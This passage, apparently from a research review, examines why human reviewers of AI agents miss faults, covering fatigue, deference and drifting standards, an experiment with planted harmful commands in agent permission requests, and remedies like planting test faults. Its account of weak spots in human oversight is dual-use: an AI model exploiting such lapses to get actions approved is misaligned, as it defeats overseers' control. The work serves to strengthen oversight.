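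The 13.6% may not hold for reviewers in general. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and they knew the experimenters were evaluating them but not on what. People who adjust their checking to the stakes would probably do better on their own projects. Each session contained only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different testers, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic also published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier. Still, 13.6% is far too low for an approval from such a reviewer to mean much.

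### Tiredness, deference and shifting standards

A person's judgment can weaken over a long search for three reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy. The person can get tired, defer to a system that has usually been right, or lose their own idea of what a good result would be.

Tiredness grows during a session and should lessen with rest. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026) describes its well-established effect on monitoring, the vigilance decrement, in which people make more critical errors the longer they work on a monotonous task. Takagi's limit of 10 or 20 generations is evidence that judging candidates is also tiring. Tiredness explains less of the change in the GitHub data, where the median reviewer did only 17 reviews over weeks or months, although a growing backlog may have worn reviewers down in other ways.

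Deference depends on the machine's record, so rest would not remove it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes pilots' loss of vigilance over time from operators' tendency to regard a highly reliable system as more competent than it is. Seeing the system fail can reduce deference quickly. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people turned away from an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, even though it still did better than humans. The reliability experiments and the GitHub data are mainly relevant to deference, though the GitHub reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more.

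The fall in Anthropic's experiment fits both explanations, because after 50 harmless requests a tester has been working for some time and has also seen the agent behave well 50 times. Researchers could separate the two by planting the same fault early in a session, late in the session and the next morning. If people caught more faults after a night's rest, tiredness would be the more likely cause.

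The loss of an independent standard has been studied least. Even a well-rested, suspicious reviewer may have nothing to compare a policy with except the other policies in the loop. The best evidence is Suga and colleagues' finding that preferences changed easily during interaction, and Takagi's point that users rate candidates relative to each other. The votes in REvolve and ICPL have the same weakness because they are also relative.

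A reviewer's preferences can improve over many rounds. Someone who has never seen a humanoid jump may discover what they want by watching several attempts, and their second standard may be better than their first. The problem is when a standard slips without the reviewer deciding to change it, for example when a slightly awkward walk begins to look normal after five rounds of worse ones. The BIRD team's method of showing raters the same clip twice could detect this. If a reviewer rated a clip in the first round and again in the last, a large difference between the ratings would show that their standard had changed, and they could say whether they had meant to change it.

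### Remedies and their results

Researchers have tested only some of the proposed remedies for inattentive review, and none in a reward design loop. One idea is to have people judge before they see the machine's choice, so that they have their own view to defend. Two experiments used this order, but neither compared it with showing the machine's choice first.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people made their own identification before receiving advice that could contradict it. Members of the public gave way to incorrect advice in 9.0% of the cases the researchers counted, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9%. The difference could come from the cadets' training or from the kind of people who become cadets. The experiment measured only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, so it does not show how often people miss a problem that the machine also misses.

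*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used the same order with pathology experts, who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their estimate to the AI's side of a medically important threshold 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The paper reports the 38 as an automation bias rate of about 7%, which understates the danger of bad advice because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the errors larger.

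People who judge before seeing the machine's answer still sometimes abandon a correct one. Judging first also leaves a record of where the person and the machine disagreed. In the Gran Turismo loop, the person could watch two or three agents and pick one before learning which the model judge had chosen. If the two almost always agreed, the team would know that from independent choices rather than from approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends tracking such disagreements, along with limited shifts and regular practice without AI.

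In Beck and colleagues' experiment, paying people for accuracy did not work, and making them supply corrections made things worse. A loop should therefore let a reviewer reject a policy with one click, and ask for the reason afterwards or leave the diagnosis to someone else. The experiment supports the general principle, though nobody has tested it with policies.

Reviewing a sample reduces the work, but there is little evidence that it makes people look more closely at each item. The interactive evolution studies that showed users only some of the candidates measured interest, variety and fatigue, not how closely users looked. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. For reward design, this would favour one thorough review of a shortlist, with force readings and several episodes,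 over a quick look at every round's winner. But the earlier decisions, including those that shaped the shortlist, would then go unreviewed.

Researchers have so far used planted faults to measure reviewers' attention. Anthropic did not test whether testers who expected planted commands would catch more of them. Planting faults in a reward design loop would take very little extra work, because most rounds already produce failed policies. A team could occasionally replace the winning policy with a discarded one whose fault it had confirmed by measurement, and record whether the reviewer rejected it.

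Short loops give too little data to judge a single reviewer. If a reviewer catches each planted fault with probability $p$, they catch all $n$ with probability $p^n$. Suppose a team plants one fault in each of REvolve's seven generations, and the reviewer catches every one. Someone with a catch rate of only 65% would do the same about 5% of the time, since $0.65^7 \approx 0.05$. To get enough data, the team would have to combine results from several searches or several people. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones that matter, because a reviewer who always rejects a flailing humanoid may still approve one that presses too hard.

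Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, inspecting long runs of approvals a second time, and showing reviewers their own approval rates next to data on later defects, but they did not test any of these measures. Rotation would help against tiredness and perhaps against deference, since a newcomer hasn't seen the loop succeed many times. But the gesture experiment replaced all its viewers in every round, and the gestures narrowed unchecked. Keeping one experienced reviewer and adding a newcomer in each round might combine the advantages, since the experienced reviewer would remember earlier rounds and the newcomer would not be used to the policy's faults.
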